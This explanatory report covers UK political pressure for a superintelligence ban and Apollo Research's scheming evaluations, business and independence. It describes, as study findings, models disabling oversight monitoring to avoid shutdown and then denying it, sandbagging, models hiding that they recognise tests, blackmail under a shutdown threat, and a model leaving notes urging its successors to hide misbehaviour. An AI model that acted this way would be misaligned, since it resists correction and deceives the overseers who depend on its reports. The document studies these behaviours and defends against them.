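Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, to pursue an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and 15 former ministers, among them the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

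This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures. Its signatories asked directly for a ban, and they knew, or could easily have found out, that the government opposed one.

Parliament had set the bill's second reading, the first debate and vote on its general principles, for 13 November, but it seems not to have taken place. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, but not Sobel's. Sobel may have postponed the reading, since the MP in charge of such a bill can choose a later date. The bill was also missing from the 28 that UK Parliament listed for 4 December.

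Without government support, Sobel's bill had almost no chance, and being on the list would have made little difference. A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister, and the Commons debates such bills on only a few Fridays each session. Parallel Parliament explains that a bill not near the top of the list is unlikely to progress if anyone objects. Of the 22 bills listed for 13 November, 13 belonged to a single Conservative MP.

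Its supporters knew this. Sobel argued that his proposal would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", a more realistic aim than changing the law. The bill did give the letter's signatories something specific to support. The Commons also debated the subject on 19 November, when the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to call for binding rules and limits on what he called "runaway machine intelligence". Davies (2026) described it in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

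### Could a ban work?

A law that depends on whether an AI system could defeat the state is hard to enforce, because a prosecutor would have to show that the system could overwhelm the army or the intelligence services, and nobody could safely run that test. ControlAI proposes letting the authorities act on precursors instead. An inspector can measure how well a model breaks into a test network, and a supplier knows how much computing power it has sold.

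But precursors are difficult to separate from ordinary progress. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding flaws in it, so a developer trying to build a more useful coding assistant could also improve the model's hacking ability. ControlAI's draft would require regulations on such overlaps but leaves ministers to set the limits. Until they did, a cautious developer might stop training general-purpose models in Britain. Some supporters of a ban would welcome that, but MPs who signed a statement praising specialised AI may not have expected it.

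A developer could also avoid the offences by moving abroad, because they cover only work that takes place at least substantially in Britain. A company that kept its researchers in London while renting computers in Texas would probably still break the law, because much of the project would be in Britain. If it moved the researchers to Texas too, it could carry on. Britain would lose the jobs and some of its influence over the company, and the risk of superintelligence would be about the same.

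ControlAI argues that a British ban should be the start of an international one. Its draft treaty would include measures to induce reluctant countries to join, and it is already lobbying in other countries. By May 2026, its one employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea Miotti says this work led to parliamentary hearings there, at which he and Connor Leahy of Conjecture testified. In the United States, where it had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. It also has one employee in Germany and plans to work in every G7 country.

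The United States is the biggest obstacle to a prohibition, because most frontier developers are there. The Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Miotti argues that middle powers could begin without the superpowers and use sanctions to get other countries to join. But Britain, Canada and Germany seem unlikely to impose sanctions on the United States over AI. Unless American policy changes, the objection about moving abroad is strong.

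### Who persuaded Burnham?

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI might improve itself without human direction. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He promised a new cabinet committee on AI and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027.

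The proposed compact has four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how they manage them, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham did not propose a ban on building superintelligence, though a strict reading of the first guardrail might rule out any system that people could not control.

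ControlAI's best claim to influence concerns the G20. The September letter asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency to pursue an agreement on AI, and Sobel made a similar request in his article. But Britain was already due to chair the G20, and a prime minister looking for an international forum would probably have thought of it without being asked.

ControlAI also had little direct access to the government. It had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, before Burnham took over. lgonza and a co-author found records of about one ministerial meeting with ControlAI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 with AI companies and other supporters of the industry. This limited access makes a direct effect on Burnham less likely, but it does not show that the campaign failed, because ControlAI had concentrated on MPs and peers outside the government.

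Burnham gave other reasons. He cited a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though AISI was highly uncertain about this. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He also said AI tools had helped attackers disrupt Britain's work and pensions department. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he found it "unbelievable" how quickly concern about AI had grown since July.

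In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) links these incidents to growing calls for developers to slow down. The incidents gave politicians real cases to cite, whereas before, ControlAI had mostly been able to offer expert warnings about the future.

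ControlAI had its 125 signatories, two Lords debates and NC12 before the summer's incidents, so it deserves much of the credit for the group of politicians who already took the subject seriously. The government adopted none of ControlAI's proposals in that period. Burnham acted after the incidents, on advice from AISI, and chose a compact that would let developers keep building.

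## How Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour

Burnham's compact would have independent experts check how developers manage risks. Apollo Research has done a narrow version of this since 2024, mostly by testing models shortly before their release. It looks for scheming. Because a model that schemed well would appear to behave well, Apollo sets up situations in which deception would help the model and records what the model does.

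### How a scheming evaluation works

Alexander Meinke lists three conditions for scheming in his talk on Apollo's tests, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The model must have a goal and pursue it consistently. It must realise that its developers did not intend this goal and would stop it if it pursued the goal openly. It must then conclude that it should work against them in secret.

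Apollo builds the first two conditions into the test and watches for the third. It calls the result "in-context scheming" because the model reads text during the test that gives it a goal and shows that its developers want something else.

One scenario concerns traffic planning. Apollo runs the model in an isolated computing environment, where it can read files and enter commands, and the test proceeds as follows:

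1. Apollo names the model TrafficFlow and gives it the goal of putting efficient public transport ahead of general traffic flow.
2. A user asks it to decide how to allocate planning resources.
3. While reading the data, the model comes across an internal message from its developers. They care more about general traffic, they will shut the model off if it does not do what they want, and they have a monitoring system in place.
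4. The model acts on its decision, either leaving the monitoring on or disabling it first.
5. If it disabled the monitoring, the testers ask whether it did so.

The log of commands shows whether the model disabled the monitoring. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" helps researchers tell whether a model disabled it deliberately or by accident. In one run, Claude 3 Opus read the developers' message, reasoned that it had to disable the monitoring to avoid being shut down, did so, and then carried out its own plan.

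If a model disables the monitoring in 20 of 100 runs and denies it in 15 of those 20, it has schemed in 20% of runs and kept up the deception in 75% of the runs where it had something to hide. The second figure can be high even for a model that rarely schemes.

In other scenarios the model appears to do what its developers want, but for the wrong reasons. One form of this is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo might tell a model that its developers will remove its knowledge of biology if it scores highly on the subject. A wrong answer could be an honest mistake, so the testers need to compare the model's scores with and without the threat. If it scores 80% without the threat and 60% with it, and the test has enough questions, ordinary error is unlikely to explain the gap.

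Apollo also varies how hard the instructions push the model. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes three settings.

| Setting | Instructions to the model | What scheming would show |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | Pursue this goal; nothing else matters | The model can work out that scheming would help |
| No nudge | Here is your goal | The model schemes with little encouragement |
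| No goal (sandbagging test only) | None | The model has a tendency it learned in training |

Only the last setting isolates the model's tendency to scheme. In the other two, a high rate might reflect its ability to scheme, its willingness to do so, or simply compliance with the prompt.

### The 2024 study and its sequel

In December 2024 Apollo published results for six frontier models, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1. The scenarios tested whether a model would disable oversight, secretly alter data or try to copy itself elsewhere. Several models schemed when the instructions pushed them strongly towards a goal. Some also deliberately underperformed when Apollo had given them no goal.

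The models differed most when Apollo questioned them afterwards. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 sometimes disabled the monitoring but usually admitted it, whereas o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of cases.

All six models are now obsolete. When Apollo repeated the tests on newer models in 2025, the more capable ones schemed more often on average. But the results varied widely, and on some tasks the newer models schemed significantly less than the older ones.

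An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed so often in testing that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company. The released version schemed about half as often when its instructions did not push it, but there was no significant change when they pushed it strongly.

Apollo later said it was unsure whether its advice had been sound or overcautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards would be used with it, and it found it hard to infer much about real use from such simple scenarios. In hindsight, it would have recommended investigating the cause of the behaviour and more safety training before deployment.

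### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo's next large study, with OpenAI in September 2025, tested whether training could reduce the behaviour. The researchers did not think current models could carry out elaborate schemes, so they counted simpler acts they called covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. A model that claimed to have finished a job it had abandoned would be taking a covert action.

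The training used deliberative alignment, in which the model learns a written set of rules, in this case against covert action and in favour of openness, and learns to reason about them before it acts. The training data also included ordinary requests that the model should accept, because a model could avoid covert actions by refusing everything, which would make it useless.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
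|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Covert actions by o3 fell from about 130 to four in every 1,000 runs. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the tests covered 26 set-ups and more than 180 environments, many very different from the training material, so the models had not just memorised the right behaviour for a few familiar situations.

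Some of the remaining failures were serious. Models occasionally cited the rules correctly and took a covert action anyway, or misquoted the rules to justify one. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. This suppressed the goal without fully removing it. In another experiment, they trained a model further on performance alone after the anti-scheming training, and its covert actions increased again. This is a practical problem because developers rarely stop improving a model's performance.

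### Evaluation awareness

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the anti-scheming training made such remarks more explicit. This also complicates the results, since a model may behave well because it recognises the test.

The researchers edited the model's reasoning to check whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. The model took more covert actions when they removed its remarks about being tested, and fewer when they added such remarks. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the model's awareness. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests.

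Apollo had noticed models mentioning that they were being evaluated earlier in 2025. In one version of the sandbagging test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 33% of the time, according to eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test*. Models that did not write out their reasoning did so 1% of the time or less. A quick check of Claude Opus 4 and other newer models on the in-context scheming tests also found a rate below 1%. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend, and they include only cases where a model explicitly mentioned being evaluated.

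A low count could also be misleading. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that more capable models would probably be better at concealing that they had recognised a test. If next year fewer models mention being tested, the tests may have become more realistic, or the models may still recognise them but no longer say so.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* gives a short finding for each model Apollo has tested. The results in the later entries are harder to interpret.

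| Date | Model | Apollo's finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (early version) | More strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence of sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal assessment; Apollo declined to give one |
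| May 2026 | Muse Spark | The highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in comparison models |

Apollo is trying to make its scenarios more realistic, partly by studying how AI agents behave in real use. It is also experimenting with changes to a model's internal computations that might suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. It expects these methods to keep evaluations informative for longer, but not indefinitely.

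### Do the tests show what they claim to show?

Some critics think the evidence was weak even before models began to recognise the tests. In July 2025 researchers at AISI, the British government's testing body, published a review of scheming research across the field. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, they complained that many studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerated their results. They compared the field to the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists read too much into chimpanzees' signs.

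Critics of the field most often cite an experiment by Anthropic, not Apollo. Researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. When models tried harmless options, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers kept removing those options until Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Much of the press coverage left out how hard the researchers had worked to get this result.

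Apollo's traffic test is open to a similar objection. The instructions give the model a goal, and the model then learns from a planted message that its developers will shut it off for pursuing that goal. A model that disables the monitoring may just be taking its instructions too literally.

Apollo responds that the strongly nudged tests were meant as an existence proof. If a model schemes even once under those conditions, it must be capable of the basic reasoning that scheming requires. This is a good argument about capability, but it doesn't support ranking models by their scores. Apollo concedes that a model with a 70% scheming rate may be no better at scheming than one with a 30% rate, since it may only be more willing to do it.

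The tests that give the model no goal are less open to the objection, because the model has no instruction to put anything above honesty, but they still depend on an artificial threat. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the tested setting.

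One remedy, proposed in *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, is to search ordinary use for any case in which a model explicitly chooses a covert strategy because it dislikes what its developers or users seem to want. Most such cases would be minor, but they would show how often this happens when nobody has set up the situation to test for it.

Another objection is that words such as "scheming" and "deception" suggest that a model has intentions like a person's. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, stresses that the results do not mean today's systems are conscious or plotting against anyone. Counting covert actions was a step towards measuring behaviour, but the definition still includes the word "deliberate", so whoever scores a run has to judge what the model was trying to do. Apollo's newer work on "oversight gaming" tests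 only whether a model adjusts its behaviour to suit whatever is grading it, and leaves open what its ultimate goals are.

### Why evaluations became the second priority

In May 2026 Apollo announced that evaluations were now its second priority. It explained in *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo had already published results showing that its tests of the simpler abilities scheming requires poorly predicted how models did on the full scheming scenarios.

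Its first priority is what it calls a science of scheming, which asks two questions:

- Will future models have misaligned preferences by default?
- Will training against misaligned preferences fail?

Apollo fears that the answer to both questions is yes, and its *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) gives three reasons. All three concern reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results.

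The first reason is that long tasks can reward bad strategies. An AI agent that spends weeks on a research project will usually get better results if it has more computing power. If it can get more computing power by exaggerating its progress, training may reward the exaggeration along with the results.

Graders also miss some cheating. If a grader catches half of the cases in which a model cheats, the model loses its reward for those and keeps it for the rest, so over time training favours cheating that is hard to detect. A stricter grader reduces the problem, but training then favours even more strongly any cheating that the grader still misses.

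Even with a perfect grader, training against scheming might fail or make the problem worse. A model could work out what the grader rewards and act honestly only to get the reward. Each reward for honesty would then teach the model to seek rewards.

Apollo is starting with this third problem. It plans to measure how strongly a model tends to try to please its grader, then train experimental models in settings where reasoning about the grader raises their scores, and track how the tendency grows. It eventually aims to find a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a property changes as models get bigger or train for longer. Researchers already have such laws for how well models predict text. A developer could use one for oversight gaming to predict the danger before training a model capable of hiding it from tests.

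There is some evidence for the first step. In July 2026 Apollo reported that reinforcement learning of the kind developers use on commercial models increased reward-seeking. But a model can seek rewards without having a secret long-term aim, so reward-seeking alone is not scheming. The plan also assumes that the same pressures will operate in future systems whatever their design, which Apollo calls a bet. Apollo illustrated its possible scaling laws with toy models that it said were not predictions.

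Apollo still tests frontier models under the new plan because it needs to see which behaviours recur across different developers' models and which are specific to one. The work on internal causes also requires information about how the developer trained a model, which testing the finished model does not provide.

### From final tests to embedded evaluators

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argued that a scheming model could escape detection at the final checkpoint if it chose carefully when to scheme and nobody understood its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might still openly show a tendency to scheme. Apollo was very uncertain about this but thought it likely enough to justify a new kind of assessment, with three levels of access.

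| Level | What outsiders examine | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Copies of the model from different stages of training | A tendency that later disappears from view |
| Data inspections | Training examples, tasks and rewards | Whether training itself rewarded scheming |
| Process reviews | The developer's record of problems and its responses | Whether repeated fixes taught the model to hide the problem |

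The last row covers a mistake that a careful developer could make. If its staff see alarming reasoning, they could train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. This may fix the cause, but doing it many times may produce a model that only sounds better.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the training records matter. Apollo compared it with other models and with pre-release checkpoints, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI later reported that during training the model had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. The two findings are compatible because such notes are not necessarily a catastrophic risk, but an outside tester without the training records could easily have missed the notes.

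Developers have good reason to be wary of granting this much access, because the records contain some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data, on computers the developer controls. It also argues that the work need not delay a release, because it can be done during training. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

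The Hugging Face break-in that July made the proposal more urgent. Between 29 September and 1 October, Apollo Research called for embedded evaluators in three posts. In the first, it asked that evaluators have the same access as an employee. In the second, it said that they should assess specific claims and report publicly on them, and in the third, it applied this to scheming.

This builds on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer might argue that its model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. Apollo now says any such case must establish four claims, and that verifying them takes deep access over a long period. An outside evaluator who sees one model for two weeks can say little about what earlier versions did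 inside the company.

OpenAI agreed to a pilot on 16 November. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess whether:

- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming fail to bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
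- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The team will see training data, checkpoints and records of flagged behaviour, but only for the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and chooses which employees the team may talk to. OpenAI has promised not to hide anything just because it is unfavourable.

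OpenAI describes this as "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Others think it breaks a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mikita Balesni, who led the safety-case paper at Apollo and later worked at OpenAI, questioned why outside assessors had to negotiate over small improvements in access after that pledge.

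The limits on publication may matter more than the limits on access. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them, but OpenAI can remove the supporting evidence, so readers would have to trust Apollo's judgement on the most sensitive points. The arrangement's main advantage is supposed to be that evaluators stay, and four months is short for that. It is still much more than Apollo had when it tested the early version of Claude Opus 4 without knowing how Anthropic had trained it.

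### Hobbhahn's testimony to the Senate

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder and chief executive, made the argument to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, before OpenAI agreed to the pilot. The hearing was called "Rogue AI". The chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, compares a scheming model to an insider threat, such as an employee who seems helpful while working against the company. He argues that AI capabilities are growing faster than developers are learning to align AI. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

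Those figures show rapid progress in capability but don't measure alignment. Hobbhahn's argument about alignment relies on a second claim, that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. Apollo's own results support this claim, since the models it tests increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Hobbhahn urged Congress to act before models learn to hide deception.

The senators were more interested in who should pay for the damage. Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers, which might make them more careful but would normally apply only after an accident. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

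## Apollo Research as an organisation

Marius Hobbhahn was finishing a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany when he co-founded Apollo in May 2023. Hobbhahn's CV also lists a part-time fellowship at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, which ended the month before. Later that year he was 27 and Apollo worked from a shared office in Whitechapel, east London, according to Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?*

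### The first team and its money

Seven people signed Apollo Research's launch post: Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun, Beren Millidge, Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture. According to *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, Braun and Bushnaq led Apollo's interpretability work with advice from Sharkey, while Balesni and Scheurer led evaluations with advice from Hobbhahn. The team of eight researchers and engineers was unusually large for a new group, but many of them had worked together before.

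Apollo Research had enough money to start but expected to fall $1.4 million short in its first year. It first estimated that it could use another $4–6 million, then increased the estimate to $7–10 million within a week because it had changed its hiring plans. It paid less than competing employers. In a separate appeal for about $600,000 to hire three researchers, it estimated that each would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including salary, visa and computing power.

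Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, supported Apollo in June 2023 and later recommended another $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. By Apollo's cost estimates, the second grant would pay for roughly 9 to 14 researchers for a year.

Apollo planned to leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, after six to 12 months, but stayed for more than two and a half years. At launch, it had not decided what kind of organisation to become after leaving. When a reader of the launch post asked why it had chosen to be a nonprofit, given that auditing AI might be lucrative, Apollo said it was still considering becoming a public benefit corporation. It said the choice would depend on how much philanthropists gave and whether it could find a product that made money and improved safety.

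Apollo was already worried about the second route, writing that trying to maximise profit from auditing or red-teaming would create "obvious perverse incentives" and that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything. It said that if it did become a company, it would make sure it had no legal duty to maximise profit and would choose investors who shared its goals. The later conversion therefore broke no promise, though Apollo had considered it the second-best option in 2023.

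### Becoming a company

In January 2026 Apollo Research took that option, citing the growing demand from developers and the need for scale. It thought safety research and tools were far behind what advanced AI required, and that it would be easier for a company than for a nonprofit to grow large enough to catch up. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

The venture capital firm 50Y led the seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had wanted to put in more than it was raising, but its announcement did not include the amount raised or the share of the company they received.

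The investors' money was for building products, and philanthropists would continue to pay for part of the governance work and some of the research. This division makes sense because few customers would pay Apollo to advise governments on loss of control, and investors would have little reason to fund that work.

The new company also had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property. Donors had paid for that work, so giving it away would have let private shareholders profit from charitable gifts. Apollo hired an outside firm to value what it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount. Without an outside valuation, the people running the company, who had also built up the nonprofit, would have been setting their own price. But Apollo did not disclose the price or name the valuer, so donors reading the announcement could not judge whether the deal was fair.

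Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's future at the time. It said the remaining funds would go towards the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting other evaluators, research on scheming or policy on loss of control. Apollo announced no decision in the posts listed on its blog over the next nine months.

### The mission seats

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of both the company and its funders. The board had three seats in January 2026, so only one was for a mission director. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that seat. He has publicly criticised OpenAI since leaving in 2024.

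A mission director may put the mission first, whereas an ordinary director must weigh it against shareholders' returns. If a frontier developer offered to buy Apollo for several times what the investors had paid, and the sale would end Apollo's work as an outside tester, an ordinary director could reasonably vote either way. A mission director could vote against the sale solely because it would end that work, without having to show that shareholders had been treated fairly.

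The mission directors' seats guarantee that somebody on the board can argue for the mission without worrying about returns. However, the other two directors could still outvote Kokotajlo, and two mission directors on a board of six would also be in a minority. Apollo did not say whether mission directors have a veto, who appoints them or who can remove them. It said it was working on further safeguards.

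### Watcher and the American offices

Apollo's main product is Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents inside companies, blocks dangerous actions as they happen and records the rest for later analysis. Apollo says in *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* that Watcher processes trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) a month for start-ups and multinationals, but it gives no sales figures.

Apollo Research had three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026 and wanted ten or more by the end of the year. It also planned to open a Washington office in June because the American government had become much more interested in its work. By late November, its *About* page gave no staff number for San Francisco and did not mention Washington. Hobbhahn's testimony in September shows that Apollo was active in Washington, but not that it had an office there. It is therefore unclear whether the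 company met its hiring target or opened the Washington office.

### Taking money from the companies it tests

Apollo generally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should become an established industry whose members earn a proper living. There is a good case for this, because testing a frontier model takes skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and it seems odd for charities to subsidise some of the richest companies in the world.

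The danger is that an evaluator will go easy on its customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to keep the banks happy. Apollo has four rules against conflicts of interest:

| Apollo's rule | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the result | A bonus for a favourable report | Hope of winning the next contract |
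| No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | A developer buying influence through a gift or shares | Product sales; money from investors who own shares in a developer |
| Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation sits out its evaluation | A researcher testing a company whose shares they own | An evaluator who hopes to work there later |
| No work that would misrepresent its research | A report that contradicts the evidence | Accurate reports that leave out important evidence |

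These rules would stop an outright bribe but do much less about the influence of repeat business. Suppose a developer pays Apollo £200,000 for a test, whatever the result, and plans three more releases that year. The fee complies with the first rule, but a harsh report could cost Apollo another £600,000 in future fees. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI lets outside teams use their own methods. This gives Apollo some protection during a test, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time.

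Selling Watcher makes this harder because Apollo's rules do not mention product sales. A developer that bought Watcher for its engineers would be making neither a grant nor an investment. Apollo published the rules two months before it announced the seed round and the separate product team. It said in January that it would first seek product customers among companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, which could well include developers it tests.

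Separate teams might help, but Apollo's are not fully separate. Alexander Meinke heads research, while Hobbhahn, the chief executive, is also listed under monitoring and product on the *About* page. The monitoring team's researchers and product staff work closely together. In October 2026 Apollo published its reflections on red-teaming Codex auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent. A developer might reasonably worry that what Apollo learned in such a test would end up in Watcher. Apollo's rule of showing sensitive information to as few people as practical should reduce that risk if it applies between the teams.

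Apollo also advises governments on the rules for frontier AI, and it would gain if those rules required outside assessments. It promises "justifiable, grounded policy proposals", but its published conflict-of-interest rules do not require it to declare its interest in outside assessments to legislators.

### Publication and secrecy

Disclosure could make up for some of these gaps. Readers can allow for a conflict of interest if they know who paid for an evaluation and what else the evaluator sells to that customer. But Apollo's published rules do not commit it to disclosing either fact with each result.

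Epoch, where Hobbhahn had worked, later showed why this matters when it built FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI models, with money from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that a contract prevented Epoch from revealing the funding until OpenAI announced a record score. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and answers. Epoch had held back some problems for independent testing, and nobody showed that the score was false. The secrecy still damaged trust, because readers had assumed the test was independent and most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

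Apollo Research's publication rules give every new project the highest level of confidentiality, and anyone who wants to release the work must justify doing so. This is for safety, because a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could help someone build one that evades it better. Apollo published an earlier version of its security rules in July 2023. As of November 2025, it was working towards formal certification under several international security standards.

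This caution makes it difficult for outsiders to spot a conflict of interest. If Apollo leaves out a result, it may be protecting the public, a developer's trade secrets or a business relationship, and the published report may look the same in all three cases. Apollo commits to accuracy in what it publishes, but it does not commit to publishing every evaluation or to refusing contracts that let the developer block publication.

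Under another security rule, Apollo says it will never actively train models for "catastrophically dangerous behavior". Its researchers do train models to behave badly on a small scale; for example, they gave one a hidden goal of sabotage. Such a model is probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the experiment probably complies. But the rule does not specify how capable a model would have to be before the same experiment became unacceptable, and Apollo's new research plan makes that question more pressing.

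### Dependence on access

Losing access to unreleased models may be a bigger problem than losing fees, because a grant can replace the fees but not the access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous.

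The terms of the OpenAI pilot can affect Apollo's findings. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have good reason to stay silent. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages.

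Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, according to terms that thezvi quotes.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with this much say over an investigation is not really being investigated independently. OpenAI replied to critics that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluations yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Both points are fair, but being allowed to ask is much weaker than having a right to speak to those employees.

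There is some evidence that Apollo will risk annoying its customers. It advised Anthropic against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, and it later declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. But its home page carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, while Apollo is assessing OpenAI's models. Such endorsements are ordinary marketing for a software company, but they are a poor idea for an assessor because they make the approval of the people it assesses part of its sales pitch.

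The relationship became less friendly in early December 2026, when Meinke said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. He added that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could request more.

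Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to tell who is right about access. The dispute does suggest that Apollo is independent, since a company that cared mainly about keeping OpenAI as a customer would probably have complained in private.

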